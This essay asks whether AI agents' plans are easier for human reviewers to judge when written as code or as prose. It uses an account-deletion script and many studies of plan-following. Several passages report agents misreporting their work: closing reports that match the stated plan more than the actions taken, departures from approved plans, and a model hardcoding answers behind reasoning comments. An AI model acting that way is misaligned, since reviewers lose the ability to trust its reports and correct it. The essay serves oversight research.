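# Whether executable code makes AI agent plans more legible than prose

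## What is being compared when an agent's plan is written as code or as prose?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as searching files, sending email, changing database records or starting other programs. A plan is a description of the actions an agent is about to take. The reviewer is the person who must approve, change or reject that plan.

Reviewing a plan in advance makes most sense where mistakes are hard to undo, such as sending a customer the wrong email. A reviewer may also know things the agent doesn't, such as which customers are in a dispute, and reading one plan usually takes less time than watching a hundred actions. These benefits depend on the reviewer being able to tell from the plan what will happen. An agent can write its plan in prose or as a program that a computer then runs, and people who build and study agents disagree about which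 shows the reviewer more clearly what will happen.

### Plans in the open agency model

In 2023 Eric Drexler, a researcher at the University of Oxford, made an influential argument for putting plans where people can see them. He objected to the usual picture of advanced AI as a single agent that both plans and acts, with its plans hidden inside it. His alternative, the open agency model, splits the work into roles. Some models generate competing plans on request, and others criticise and compare them. Separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while other systems monitor the results so that the plan can change. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later restatement, people choose among the plans, and AI systems advise them on problems and trade-offs. Because the model specifies only roles, one very capable system could fill several of them.

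In such an arrangement, one system proposes a plan and others evaluate it and act on it, so the plan must exist outside any one model. Drexler therefore describes plans in an open agency as "externalized and interpretable". He qualifies this in a footnote, saying that the components that act on a plan can necessarily interpret it, while humans "may" be able to, "with caveats" that he does not list. He adds that plans are at least not Transformer activations (the arrays of numbers inside a language model), and that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection.

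The model therefore guarantees that a machine will read the plan, but not that a human will. Drexler does not specify the plan's form either. Rejecting poorly explained plans would help only if reviewers could recognise a poor explanation, and a fluent explanation of the wrong plan would still pass.

### Prose plans, code plans and pseudocode

Suppose a company asks an agent to chase late payments. Its plan might be one sentence: "Send a reminder to every customer whose invoice is more than a month overdue." It might also be a short script in the programming language Python, here without its set-up lines:

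```
for invoice in billing.open_invoices():
    if (today - invoice.due_date).days > 30:
        mail.send(invoice.customer.email, REMINDER)
```

The sentence is a prose plan, written in ordinary language that the agent or another model must interpret in order to act. The script is a code plan, a program that runs unchanged once the reviewer approves it.

This distinction is much older than language models. In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) contrasted two views of how plans are used. In the plan-as-program view, a simple mechanism steps through the plan and performs each operation without using judgment. Each basic operation produces the same action whatever the context. In the plan-as-communication view, a plan is like instructions from one person to another, and whoever uses it has to work out at every step what the words mean in the current situation.

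Their example of the second kind is a set of walking directions from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away. The directions fit in one sentence, beginning "left out the door, down to the end of the street". Three people who did not know the area followed them without difficulty. The sentence left out a detour around a fence and the need to cross an avenue, and it named a street that had no sign at that corner. The walkers supplied the rest from common sense and from what they could see. Agre and Chapman preferred this account of plans, partly because they doubted that anyone could spell out a realistic activity in full. They were explaining how plans guide action, not how people review them, but the example is relevant to review too. The omissions make the directions short and easy to read, but they also mean that nobody could have worked out the exact route from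 the sentence alone.

Pseudocode falls between code and prose: it is laid out like a program, with loops and conditions, but no computer can run it. In *CODEPLAN*, Wen, Guan and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write a Python-like outline before answering a question, and deliberately did not require the outline to run. They gave three reasons: an outline of the logic was enough for their purpose, pseudocode uses fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes), and models in a pilot study still struggled to write fully working code for varied tasks. One of their sample plans, for a question comparing renewable energy sources, assigns solar power a feasibility of 0.8 and wind 0.7. Those numbers don't come from anything in the question or the plan, but they look like data because they appear where a program would store its data.

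In *CodeAgents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) also had agents plan in pseudocode. In one version of their system, the planning model then turned the pseudocode into working Python. One household plan in the paper checks whether the agent is close to the bread and, if not, looks for it. This is easy to follow, but it pairs an "assert" with an "else", which Python does not allow. After someone approves such a plan, a model must still translate it before anything can happen. Pseudocode therefore belongs with prose when the aim is to know exactly what will run, even though it looks like code.

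### How agents came to write code

Early language-model agents mostly requested actions in a fixed text format or in JSON, a notation for structured data, naming one tool and its inputs at a time. Some researchers instead had models write code to control robots and game characters. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed Python as a general format for all of an agent's actions and compared it with text and JSON on 17 models. On 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, code gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17. The strongest model, a GPT-4 version from late 2023, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It also needed about two fewer turns on average with code. The weaker open models mostly failed in every format.

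Wang and colleagues' explanation has two main parts. Models have seen a lot of code in training, and one piece of code can loop over many items and pass one tool's output to the next, while the other formats need a separate action each time. Neither part is about human readers. In their design, the agent uses Python only to interact with the computer environment and talks to its user in natural language. It also writes its code one piece at a time, reading each result before writing the next piece, so a reviewer could inspect the next step but would not have a whole plan to approve.

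Companies adopted the idea in commercial products in 2025, again mainly for performance. *Code Mode*, by Varda and Pai at the internet company Cloudflare, reported that agents handled more tools, and more complicated ones, when they wrote code to call them. In November of that year, Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* described an example in which the same change cut the text a model had to process from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. It also mentioned privacy, since data can move between two systems without passing through the model. In 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* announced scripts that direct other agents, running tens to hundreds of them at once. Legibility does appear in the product's documentation, where Anthropic recommends such a script to users who want the coordination in a form they "can read and rerun".

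OpenAI's guidance for a similar feature supports the opposite view. *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes how a model can write JavaScript that calls tools in loops and in parallel, but advises developers to use direct, single calls by default for actions that change data or need approval, to keep "a clear authorization boundary". The documentation doesn't elaborate, but a likely reason is that a direct call shows the reviewer one tool and the actual values it will receive, while a line inside a loop may run once or a thousand times, on values that nobody knows yet when the reviewer reads it. Developers can also have a program pause for approval at certain calls, so that the reviewer assesses the individual action instead of the plan.

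### What "legible" covers

A plan is legible if a given reviewer, in the time available, can tell what it will do and whether it should be carried out. This definition is stricter than common usage, which does not distinguish reading a text from predicting its effects or judging whether anyone wants them.

The payment script shows how much these can differ. Anyone who knows a little Python can read its three lines in a few seconds. Predicting what it does takes more care, because the loop goes through invoices rather than customers, so a customer with three late invoices will get three identical reminders. The prediction also depends on what the billing system counts as an open invoice, which the script does not show. If disputed invoices are on that list, those customers will get reminders too. Whether they should is a matter of judgment, and a reviewer who has traced every line correctly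 may still not know the answer.

Everyone can read the prose version, and a manager can object to the policy at once ("not the customers we are negotiating with"). But the sentence does not specify how many emails a customer with three late invoices will receive, so the number depends on how the agent later interprets it.

Much of the writing in favour of code is about whether people can read it, or about something weaker. The survey *If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand* (2024) defines code as formal language that is both "human-interpretable and machine-executable", so human understanding is part of the definition and there is nothing to test. The survey also compares a small Python class with an ordinary-language description of it and finds the code better structured and more coherent, but it did not ask readers what the program would do. Wen and colleagues rate planning methods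 for interpretability in a comparison table, and give free-form prose plans the same tick as their own code-like ones. Only methods that keep the plan in learned internal codes get no tick. By that standard, which is close to Drexler's remark about activations, a plan is interpretable if it consists of words or symbols a person could look at. Both prose and code meet this standard, so it cannot help anyone choose between them.

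### Who is reviewing

Legibility also depends on the reader. A programmer who maintains the company's billing system knows what counts as an open invoice and may spot the triple reminder immediately. An outside programmer can follow the loop just as well, but has to look up the billing function or guess what it does from its name. Someone who does not program may get the gist from words like "invoice" and "send", but will probably miss the rest.

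The people who can read code are often not the people who know enough to judge the plan. The head of accounts knows which customers should be left alone but may never have read a line of Python. Code may therefore be legible to the maintainer but not to the person whose approval counts, so a claim that it is legible is incomplete unless it specifies the reader. Legibility also depends on how much time the reader has, since a maintainer who easily follows three lines may have only ten minutes to review six hundred.

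### The dispute

The argument for code is that the text a reviewer approves is the text that runs. A model interprets a prose plan after the reviewer has approved it, perhaps in circumstances the reviewer never considered, so its actions can differ from what the reviewer understood without contradicting the plan. Operations in code have fixed meanings, so if two reviewers disagree about how many reminders a customer will get, they can find out by tracing the script or testing it on a copy of the data. With a prose plan, they can't settle the question until the agent acts. Defenders of code can concede that it is harder to read, but they would say that the ease of reading prose is partly an illusion, because readers fill the gaps without noticing and the agent may fill them differently.

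Defenders of prose can point to the walking directions. People understand each other's plans because they leave out what both sides already know, and a plan that spells everything out can bury the one decision that matters under routine detail. Prose can also give the purpose of an action. The script above omits the company's reason for sending reminders, and without it a reviewer can check what the plan does but has little basis for judging whether it is a good idea. A script's text also doesn't fix its whole meaning, because the script depends on outside functions and data, and a script that directs other agents typically gives them instructions in prose. Most people cannot read code, and if they ask a model to explain the script, they are reviewing the model's prose rather than the script itself.

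However, a reader could at least discover errors in an explanation of a script by comparing it with the script. How much this helps depends on whether anyone makes the comparison.

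## What does code settle that prose leaves open?

The difference between prose and code is clearer in a plan that destroys data than in one that sends reminders. Suppose an online service asks its agent to clear out old accounts, and the agent proposes this prose plan: "Warn customers who have been inactive for a year, then delete their accounts." The service also wants customers to have a month to respond to the warning, and wants anyone who still uses the service to keep their account, but nobody wrote down either requirement.

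The agent could instead propose a short Python script:

```
from datetime import datetime, timedelta
from company import accounts, mail

CUTOFF = datetime.now() - timedelta(days=365)
VERY_OLD = datetime(1970, 1, 1)

deleted = 0
for account in accounts.list_all():
    last_login = account.last_login or VERY_OLD
    if last_login < CUTOFF:
        mail.send(account.email, "inactivity_warning")
        accounts.delete(account.id)
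        deleted += 1

print(deleted, "accounts deleted")
```

This script would delete 412 of the company's 10,000 accounts. Of those 412, 37 belong to paying customers who use the service only through its programming interface, which lets their software connect to it directly. They never log in, so the database has no login date for them.

### The script line by line

The prose plan doesn't define "inactive" or give a waiting period, and it leaves several smaller matters open. The script settles nearly all of them.

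| Question the sentence leaves open | Line in the script | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Which customers does the plan cover? | `for account in accounts.list_all():` | The loop goes through all 10,000 accounts, paying and free alike. |
| What counts as activity? | `account.last_login` | Only logging in counts. |
| What about an account with no login date? | `or VERY_OLD` | Python substitutes 1 January 1970, so the account counts as inactive. |
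| How long is a year, and counted from when? | `CUTOFF = datetime.now() - timedelta(days=365)` | A year is 365 days, counted back from the moment the script starts. |
| How long after the warning does the deletion come? | `mail.send(...)`, then `accounts.delete(...)` | The deletion follows at once. |
| What if the customer responds to the warning? | none | The response changes nothing, because the account has already gone. |

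Two of these answers are wrong. The script counts only logins as activity and treats a missing date as a very old one, so 37 paying customers lose their accounts. It also has no waiting period, so all 412 customers receive a warning only a moment before their accounts disappear.

The missing waiting period is the easier mistake to find, because anyone who can follow a loop will see the deletion directly under the warning. The line about login dates shows that some accounts may have no login date and that the script treats those accounts as very old. It doesn't show whose accounts they are, so a reviewer would have to know, or think to ask, which customers never log in. The numbers 412 and 37 aren't in the script either, because they depend on the database. The reviewer would need a dry run (a trial with the deletions switched off) to learn how many accounts would be deleted.

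Still, a reviewer can ask about `or VERY_OLD`. A program that compares dates has to do something when a date is missing, and whatever it does leaves a trace in the code. The prose plan doesn't mention missing dates, so a reviewer who approves it leaves the agent to decide how to handle them. The agent may or may not check for other signs of use before it treats a customer as inactive. Many readers will also assume a reasonable interval between "warn" and "then delete" without noticing that the plan doesn't specify one.

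The script also leaves open whether `accounts.delete` erases an account permanently or only hides it, because a script's text never determines how the outside services and models it calls behave.

### Fixed meaning and Dijkstra's argument

Defenders of code often conflate two arguments, one about the language of the plan and the other about what happens between approval and action. One can hold without the other, so it helps to consider them separately.

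The argument about language is that code has a fixed meaning. In Python, `a or b` gives `a` unless `a` is missing, zero or empty, in which case it gives `b`. This holds on every run, whether or not the reader knows the rule. English has no comparable rule for how much time "then" implies, or for whether a customer whose software connects every night is "inactive".

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the best-known case for formal languages in his late-1970s note *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. He was answering people who disliked that computers obey even obviously mistaken instructions, and who hoped for machines that would take orders in ordinary language and interpret them sensibly. Dijkstra replied that giving the machine more work does not necessarily leave people with less, because they also have to communicate with it, and changing the interface can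 make more work for both. He cited the history of mathematics, which he said stagnated while it was done in words and advanced once people such as Vieta and Descartes gave it symbols.

His central claim is that the few simple rules formal texts must obey exclude a great deal of nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. He wrote that what people call the naturalness of their native tongue comes down to the ease of making "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". The deletion plan fits this description. "Warn, then delete" sounds considerate, but an agent could follow it and still delete the account before the customer has opened the email.

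Language models now routinely accept instructions in ordinary language, though Dijkstra suspected in the note that machines programmable this way would be as hard to make as to use. He also guessed that if ordinary language had been the only way to use computers from the start, computer science would consist mainly of finding a way from there to a well-defined formal system. That guess has held up better, since an agent that turns a request into Python before acting does this on a small scale each time.

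The usual reply to Dijkstra is that a precise text can state the wrong intention precisely. He conceded this when he described the machine behind a programming language as an automaton "perfectly capable of carrying out nonsensical instructions". The deletion script is valid Python, and it would run to the end without an error and report that it had deleted 412 accounts.

He did credit programming languages with making many silly mistakes produce an error message instead of a wrong answer. The script shows how easily a programmer can lose that protection. Without `or VERY_OLD`, Python would raise an error when comparing a missing date with the cutoff, and the script would stop at the first customer without a login date. Some accounts earlier in the list would already be gone, but someone would have to look into the error. Because the agent supplied a default date, the script fails without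 reporting an error.

Programs that models write tend to fail by omitting or misstating a condition in the request. In *Natural Language Planning via Coding and Inference Scaling*, Amonkar, Le Bras and Zhang (2025) had models write programs to schedule meetings and plan trips. When they examined the failures of one large model, DeepSeek-R1, they found few syntax errors in its Python. Nearly all the programs that produced a wrong plan, or none, had this fault. The researchers also inspected ten trip-planning programs by another model, o3-mini, that had given correct answers. In two of them, the model had typed in the solution instead of having the program calculate it, under comments setting out its reasoning. A reader who assumed from the form of those two programs that they searched for an answer would have been mistaken.

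Precision therefore makes it possible to find a mistake, because a particular line contains it, but whether anyone finds it depends on the reviewer. Dijkstra's argument is strongest when the reviewer can read the notation well and knows what the company wants.

### From approval to action

The other argument for code is that the text a reviewer approves is also the text that runs. With prose, a model still has to interpret the plan when the agent acts, even if the company gives the agent the exact sentence the reviewer approved.

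Dijkstra described the trade-off in *Some Comments on the Aims of MIRFAC*, a letter from the early 1960s about a project for programming in plain English. He observed that a human servant is useful because of a kind of "disobedience". People give sloppy orders and expect the servant to do what they meant. This creates a real risk that the servant will do something completely unintended. An agent with a prose plan is in the same position. Under the same approved sentence, it might notice a paying customer on the deletion list and hold back, or it might decide that a customer who only writes to the help desk is inactive.

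Several studies from 2026 measured how far agents depart from prose plans. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) most closely resembles real plan approval. In it, 16 developers reviewed and revised coding plans, once in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex (coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI) and once in the researchers' own system. Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans without human help. The researchers traced 51 specific requests that developers had added and that appeared in the accepted plans.

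With the ordinary plan modes, the agents fulfilled 11 of 18 requests. One developer asked the agent to compare the finished work with every requirement in the original assignment. The accepted plan included this comparison, but the agent never made it. Another plan included a shared data-handling module, to avoid changing 83 places in the code one by one. The agent wrote the module but used it in only one place and changed the others individually. All 32 implementations passed the researchers' tests of the required behaviour, so those tests would not have revealed these departures from the plans.

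Plans in the researchers' own system were also in prose, but they listed assumptions, decisions and acceptance criteria separately, and the agent had to record evidence for the criteria it could check. With these plans, agents fulfilled 31 of 33 requests. In one of the two failures, the agent ordered a list using a mechanism that the plan had ruled out. Six of the seven requests that agents missed with ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or delivery in stages, which a list of criteria would help with. The comparison between the systems is rough because the two sets of requests differed in size and content, but the result suggests that structure and record-keeping can remove much of the gap without any code.

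In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models write plans, then gave each model its plan as text while it worked. A rule-based checker recorded whether the agents carried out the steps in the planned order, allowing extra actions in between. Depending on the model, they did so in 12% to 45% of runs on three benchmarks, which covered household tasks in a simulated home, websites and software repair. On another website benchmark, they did so in 42% to 68% of runs. Agents followed longer plans less often. In the simulated home, they kept to plans of four or five steps in 37% to 50% of runs, and to plans of six or seven steps in 5% to 21%.

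The checker agreed only weakly with two human annotators, scoring 0.31 and 0.34 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The annotators agreed with each other hardly any better, at 0.35. Even with the plan and a complete record of the agent's actions, they often disagreed about whether the agent had followed the plan. The annotation instructions may explain some of this disagreement, but we would also expect it if prose plans don't have a fixed meaning. In that case, a reviewer may be unable to tell whether the agent followed its plan, even after it has finished.

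Oota and colleagues also had a language model grade the plans, and the grades hardly predicted success. In the simulated home, one model's plans for the ordinary agent loop tied for its best average grade but had its lowest success rate, 48%. The success rate was 84% when a program enforced the order of the steps in a hierarchical plan and left only the individual steps to the model. A human reviewer who approves a plan because it reads well could be misled in the same way.

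*RunAgent* (2026) shows a similar contrast. It describes a system that interprets prose plans and checks constraints during the run. The system, which used the model GPT-4o, scored 81.1% on a calendar-scheduling benchmark with the checks and 75.4% without them. When GPT-4o received the same plans directly, with instructions to carry them out, it did slightly worse than when it had no plan. The system and GPT-4o alone used the same plans and the same model, so the difference between them came from the procedure for interpreting the plans, which a reviewer reading the plans would not have seen.

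In everyday use the departures look milder. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 2,646 recorded sessions in which a coding agent had stated a plan to a developer. On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of the steps. The measure is coarse because it sorts all actions into six types, such as reading and writing. An agent that planned to edit one file but edited another could still count as having kept to its plan. They also found that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its closing report tended to resemble the plan instead of its actions, so a developer who relies on the report may never learn of the change.

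Departing from a plan isn't always a fault. In those sessions it had no relation to whether developers later modified the agent's code. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) found cases where following the plan did harm. They examined 21,120 runs of agents repairing software under several versions of a standard plan, which told the agent to find the bug, reproduce it with a test, fix it and check the fix. Agents skipped, reordered and added phases. When a version of the plan put the fix before the test, one model often still wrote the test first, as it normally did. Overall, the agents repaired more bugs with the standard plan than with none, and even more when the system repeated the plan every five steps. But each model also solved some problems only without the plan, typically because the plan required a test, and the model wrote a faulty one and kept adjusting its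 fix to suit it.

These findings fit Agre and Chapman's view that whoever uses a plan has to work out its meaning along the way. They also show that a reviewer can't tell in advance whether an agent will depart from its plan sensibly or harmfully, because neither departure is in the text. Most of the figures come from small or older models, and stronger ones may follow plans more closely, but the developers in Felder and colleagues' study used two of the main commercial coding agents.

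A code plan avoids this second interpretation only if the system runs the approved script unchanged. If the script fails halfway and the agent rewrites it, the reviewer has approved a different script from the one that now runs. The advantage depends on the company's approval process as well as on the use of code.

### Separating notation from execution

Agents often solve problems more accurately when they write code. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this improvement comes from writing in code or from running it. Six models attempted 1,113 problems from 40 kinds of task, including arithmetic, sorting and route-finding, all with answers that a computer could check.

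The models attempted each problem both by reasoning in prose, with code forbidden, and by writing a Python program and tracing it themselves, step by step, to predict its output. The researchers also ran the same programs in Python. Prose reasoning gave the right answer 17.21% of the time, tracing the code 17.37%, and running it 48.84%. Running the code thus beat prose by 31.6 points, while switching from prose to code without running it made no detectable difference (a gain of 0.15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.61).

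The researchers break down the gap between running a program and simulating it as follows:

*advantage of running = P(program correct) × P(model misreads it) − P(program faulty) × P(model gets the right answer anyway)*

The first product shows that interpretation spoiled a correct program in 33.08% of cases. The second shows that an interpreter reached the right answer from wrong instructions in 1.61%, about a twentieth as often. Subtracting the second from the first gives the observed difference of 31.47 points between running and simulating. The second product measures Dijkstra's useful disobedience, at least for this kind of task.

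That ratio probably wouldn't carry over to deleting accounts, where a model can use common sense, such as knowing that companies don't want to delete paying customers. Common sense helps little with a sorting problem. The programs that failed when run also illustrate the reply to Dijkstra. About 70% of them finished but gave a wrong answer, and the rest had syntax errors, crashed or ran out of time.

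The gap is smaller for newer models. On a subset of 350 problems, GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% with prose, 41.4% when simulating code and 54.0% when Python ran it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.7% of 330 scored problems with prose, 73.4% of 158 when simulating code and 77.5% of 138 when Python ran it. Because the number of scored problems differs, these percentages are not directly comparable, and the higher ones for code may not mean that the notation helped. Claude Opus 4.6 got the most answers right in prose.

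Tong and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that code is never worse than prose. They model a prose explanation as the code's essential content plus variation in wording that has no bearing on the answer. Under that assumption, prose can only add noise. A defender of prose plans would reject the assumption because a stated purpose is not noise. The researchers accept that their model may fail where prose carries useful information that the code omits.

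The experiment supports the argument about what happens after a plan is approved, because most of the benefit came from no longer having a model interpret the text to produce the result. It provides no direct evidence about human readers, since no one was asked to read the programs or the prose. A notation that makes no difference to a language model could still help or hinder a human reviewer.

### Plan form and the agent's own success

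Other studies that compare forms of plan also measure whether the agent succeeds, not whether a reviewer can judge the plan. Their results vary a good deal. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues, 2026) tested numbered lists, checklists, pseudocode and narrative prose on 158 website tasks that agents without a plan had failed in all 25 attempts. GPT-4.1 mini generally did well with narrative plans and Qwen 2.5 with checklists. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 8.2% of the tasks at least once when it followed its own pseudocode, against 5.7% with its own numbered lists. But the best result overall, 10.7%, came from Gemini following numbered lists written by GPT-4.1 mini. These are differences of a few tasks, and they don't favour any one form. The paper describes pseudocode as "not designed for human readability", but the experiment didn't involve human readers.

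Amonkar and colleagues compared models that wrote out a plan for a scheduling problem directly with models that wrote a program to produce one. Programs often did better, but DeepSeek-V3, a large model, benefited from programming only when arranging meetings, not when planning trips, and the strongest reasoning models solved all the calendar problems without writing code. DeepSeek-R1 produced more than twice as much reasoning text when asked for Python as when asked for a plan, because it kept searching for the solution itself instead of leaving the search to the program. The paper credits programs with more "interpretability and control", but this study too did not ask anyone to interpret them.

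*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) is more relevant to reviewers because it compares the agents' plans with plans based on human annotations. The agents' formal plans used PDDL, a planning language in which each action has stated preconditions and effects. Across 104 website tasks, a language model judged that 84.6% of the steps in the PDDL plans corresponded to a step in the human plan, against 70.6% for prose. The PDDL plans were also shorter, averaging 4.4 steps against 5.5 for prose and 3.0 for the human plans. Fewer superfluous steps would presumably help a reader, although most of the agents' failures came later, when they tried to carry out the steps on real websites.

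A formal notation may settle little, as one of the paper's examples shows. The human plan called for a search for Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015. The agent's prose step restricted the search to model years before 2015, "i.e., 2014 and earlier". The PDDL step was `(filter_by_year "before 2015")`. Both omit the 1992 lower limit. The PDDL step also leaves the upper limit as ordinary English inside quotation marks, for a model to interpret later. The prose is more exact about that limit because it states that 2014 is the last year included.

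## What can a machine check in a code plan, and what is left for a person?

A property of a plan is checkable if a mechanical procedure can test whether it holds. The account-deletion script has several checkable properties. If someone ran the right check, even a reviewer who never worked out what `or VERY_OLD` does could learn that the script would delete the accounts of 37 paying customers.

### Five checks on the deletion script

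The simplest check is to list the script's outside calls. A short program can pick out the three functions that touch the company's systems: `accounts.list_all`, `mail.send` and `accounts.delete`. A reviewer can then see that the script sends email and deletes accounts, and may ask whether deletion is permanent. The list doesn't show how often each function is called, for which customers, or what happens inside it. With the prose plan, the reviewer could ask the agent or a second model which tools the job will need. The answer may well be right, but it is a prediction of what the agent will do, and agents with prose plans often skip steps or add new ones.

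A dry run shows more. It runs the same script with harmless stand-ins for `mail.send` and `accounts.delete`, which record each call and do nothing else. (Switching off only the deletions would still send 412 customers a warning under a plan nobody has approved.) The record might look like this:

```
WOULD DELETE  account 0318  last login 2023-11-02  free
WOULD DELETE  account 0774  NO LOGIN DATE          paid
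...
412 accounts, 37 with no login date
```

The script already counts the accounts it deletes, so reporting the total of 412 takes no extra thought. The 37 accounts with no login date stand out only because whoever set up the dry run decided to print the dates and mark the missing ones. The dry run's record describes the database at one moment, so running the script three days later may delete a slightly different set of accounts.

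The closest equivalent to a dry run for a prose plan is a model's forecast. *From Control to Foresight* (2026) proposes that the agent present several possible futures, with their risks and trade-offs, for a person to compare before approving any action. But a model can only forecast from what it already knows or assumes. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested this limit in models choosing their own next actions. Three open models each faced 1,590 decisions in a simulated household, with four possible actions per decision. The models chose correctly 8 to 11 percentage points more often when told what each action would actually lead to. When they predicted the outcomes themselves, their accuracy changed by at most 1.2 points. The smallest model predicted success for 86% of the actions that failed.

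Predictions did help over whole tasks. One model's success rate rose from 81.3% to 90.3% when it used its own predictions, about the same gain as when it was given the true outcomes. Chen and Chen attribute this mainly to the predictions restating information the model already had, since notes that only repeated earlier observations produced two thirds of the gain. Predictions from a larger model also improved the smallest model's choices by 5 points. The experiment involved no human reviewers. Still, restating information the agent already has is unlikely to reveal that 37 customers have no login date if the agent has never checked for missing dates.

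An agent with a prose plan could also look up the inactive accounts and show the reviewer a list. But it must interpret "inactive" again when it acts, so it might delete different accounts from those on the list. The company could avoid this by approving the list itself and having a program delete exactly those accounts, but then the plan is no longer only prose.

A test on invented accounts covers cases that today's database may not contain.

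| Invented account | What the script does | What the company wants |
|---|---|---|
| Logged in last week | Keeps it | Keep it |
| Last login 14 months ago, no other use | Warns and deletes at once | Warn, then wait a month |
| No login date, but the customer's software connected last night | Warns and deletes at once | Keep it |
| Opened this morning, customer has not logged in yet | Warns and deletes at once | Keep it |

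No account like the one in the last row existed on the day of the dry run, so the record of 412 deletions could not have revealed the problem. A machine can fill in the middle column, but a person has to fill in the right one. A reviewer could put the same four cases to an agent with a prose plan and get sensible answers to all of them, but those answers would not bind the agent, which might treat a similar account differently in the middle of a long task.

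Comparison with an earlier script is useful when the company has approved something similar before. Suppose last year's version skipped accounts with no login date. An ordinary comparison tool would show this change, with a minus sign for the old line and plus signs for the new ones:

```
-    if account.last_login and account.last_login < CUTOFF:
+    last_login = account.last_login or VERY_OLD
+    if last_login < CUTOFF:
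```

The reviewer now has a few changed lines to ask about instead of a whole script. But if last year's script also deleted accounts straight after the warning, the comparison won't show that fault, because that part of the script hasn't changed. Comparing two prose plans is less informative, since the same sentence can lead to different actions and a change in wording may not affect what the agent does.

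*How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (O'Brien, 2025), an interview study of 14 scientists, describes what can happen without a mechanical comparison of the old and new code. One scientist gave ChatGPT about 250 lines of camera-control code and asked for a new feature. The model returned a version without the lines that turned the cameras on, and the scientist noticed only the next day, after a night with no recordings. Another participant, when reluctant to read the code, asked the model what it had changed, using the model's own account in place of a mechanical comparison.

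The company could also check a rule, such as "no deletion within 30 days of the warning", by having a program compare the times of each warning and deletion in the dry run's record. All 412 accounts fail this check. The company can also put the rule into the script as an assertion, a line that stops the program with an error if a stated condition doesn't hold. With the prose plan, a second model would have to judge whether "warn, then delete" satisfies the rule, and it could reasonably decide either way, because the sentence allows a month's wait but doesn't require one. Adding the rule to the sentence would help, but the agent could still overlook it when it acts. The company could build the rule into its account system, which would stop any agent from breaking it, but a reviewer of the prose plan would then learn of the conflict only after the agent had started work.

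### Who states the property

Passing a check means only that the stated property holds. If the agent rewrites the script to wait 30 days, the new version will satisfy the rule about warnings but may still delete the accounts of the 37 paying customers. It is worse when the rule contains the same mistake as the script. The original script satisfies the rule "delete only accounts with no login in the past year" for all 412 accounts, including those 37. Someone who knows the business has to notice that logging in is the wrong measure of activity.

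Agents can help people state what they want. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant, Aporia, that asks yes-or-no questions about a planned feature, such as whether authors should be able to see who reviewed their paper. It keeps the answers in an editable list and turns each one into a set of tests. Fourteen programmers used Aporia for one 25-minute task and Claude Code for another, with both tools running the same model. Afterwards they described from memory the rules their program enforced. 12.1% of the rules they described conflicted with the code when they had used Claude Code, compared with 4.7% when they had used Aporia.

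The tests may have contributed little to the benefit. Eleven of the 14 participants said they didn't always engage with them, and most checked the result by trying out the application. Participants liked the list of decisions much better, and made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code. The questions probably helped by making people think about the rules at all, though some participants used the names of the tests to decide what to try. Aporia can test only decisions about behaviour, and Kasibatla and colleagues warn that the agent may never ask the question that matters. For the deletion plan, that question is what to do about customers who never log in.

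A machine can find some of these questions by comparing several programs for the same request. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, had a model write several candidate programs and several tests, then ran every test on every candidate. Their system, TiCoder, asks the user first about the test that divides the candidates most evenly:

*score of a test = size of the smaller group ÷ size of the larger group*

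Suppose an agent writes five deletion scripts. Three delete an account with no login date, and two keep it. A test with such an account scores 2/3. An account that logged in last week scores 0, because all five scripts keep it and the user's answer would not rule any of them out. The method would therefore lead to a question about missing login dates even if nobody had thought of them. But if all five scripts delete accounts straight after the warning, no invented account will reveal a difference in timing, and the missing month will go unnoticed.

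Fakhoury and colleagues tested whether such questions help by asking 15 programmers to find the correct function, if there was one, among five suggestions from a model. The programmers were right 40% of the time without help and 84% of the time when they first approved or rejected two tests. When they had to supply the expected output themselves, they were right 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than without help. The researchers had picked tests that would eliminate at least one faulty function, so some of the improvement came from having fewer functions to compare.

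One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the correct answer is 0, and everyone who saw that answer approved it. Half of those who had to work it out themselves answered 3, a mistake that makes the system discard every program that handles the case correctly. People seem to recognise a right answer more easily than they produce one, but they might also approve a plausible wrong answer. In another task, participants did reject the wrong answers that the system showed them.

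### Judging the output instead of the code

A person who can't read a program may still be able to tell whether its result is right. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, tested this with queries in SQL, a language for retrieving information from databases. One request was for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A plausible but wrong query collects the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returns the names that appear in both lists. The mistake is hard to see in the SQL, even for experts. It becomes obvious in a tiny database where Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, because the query returns "Alice" although neither student has both.

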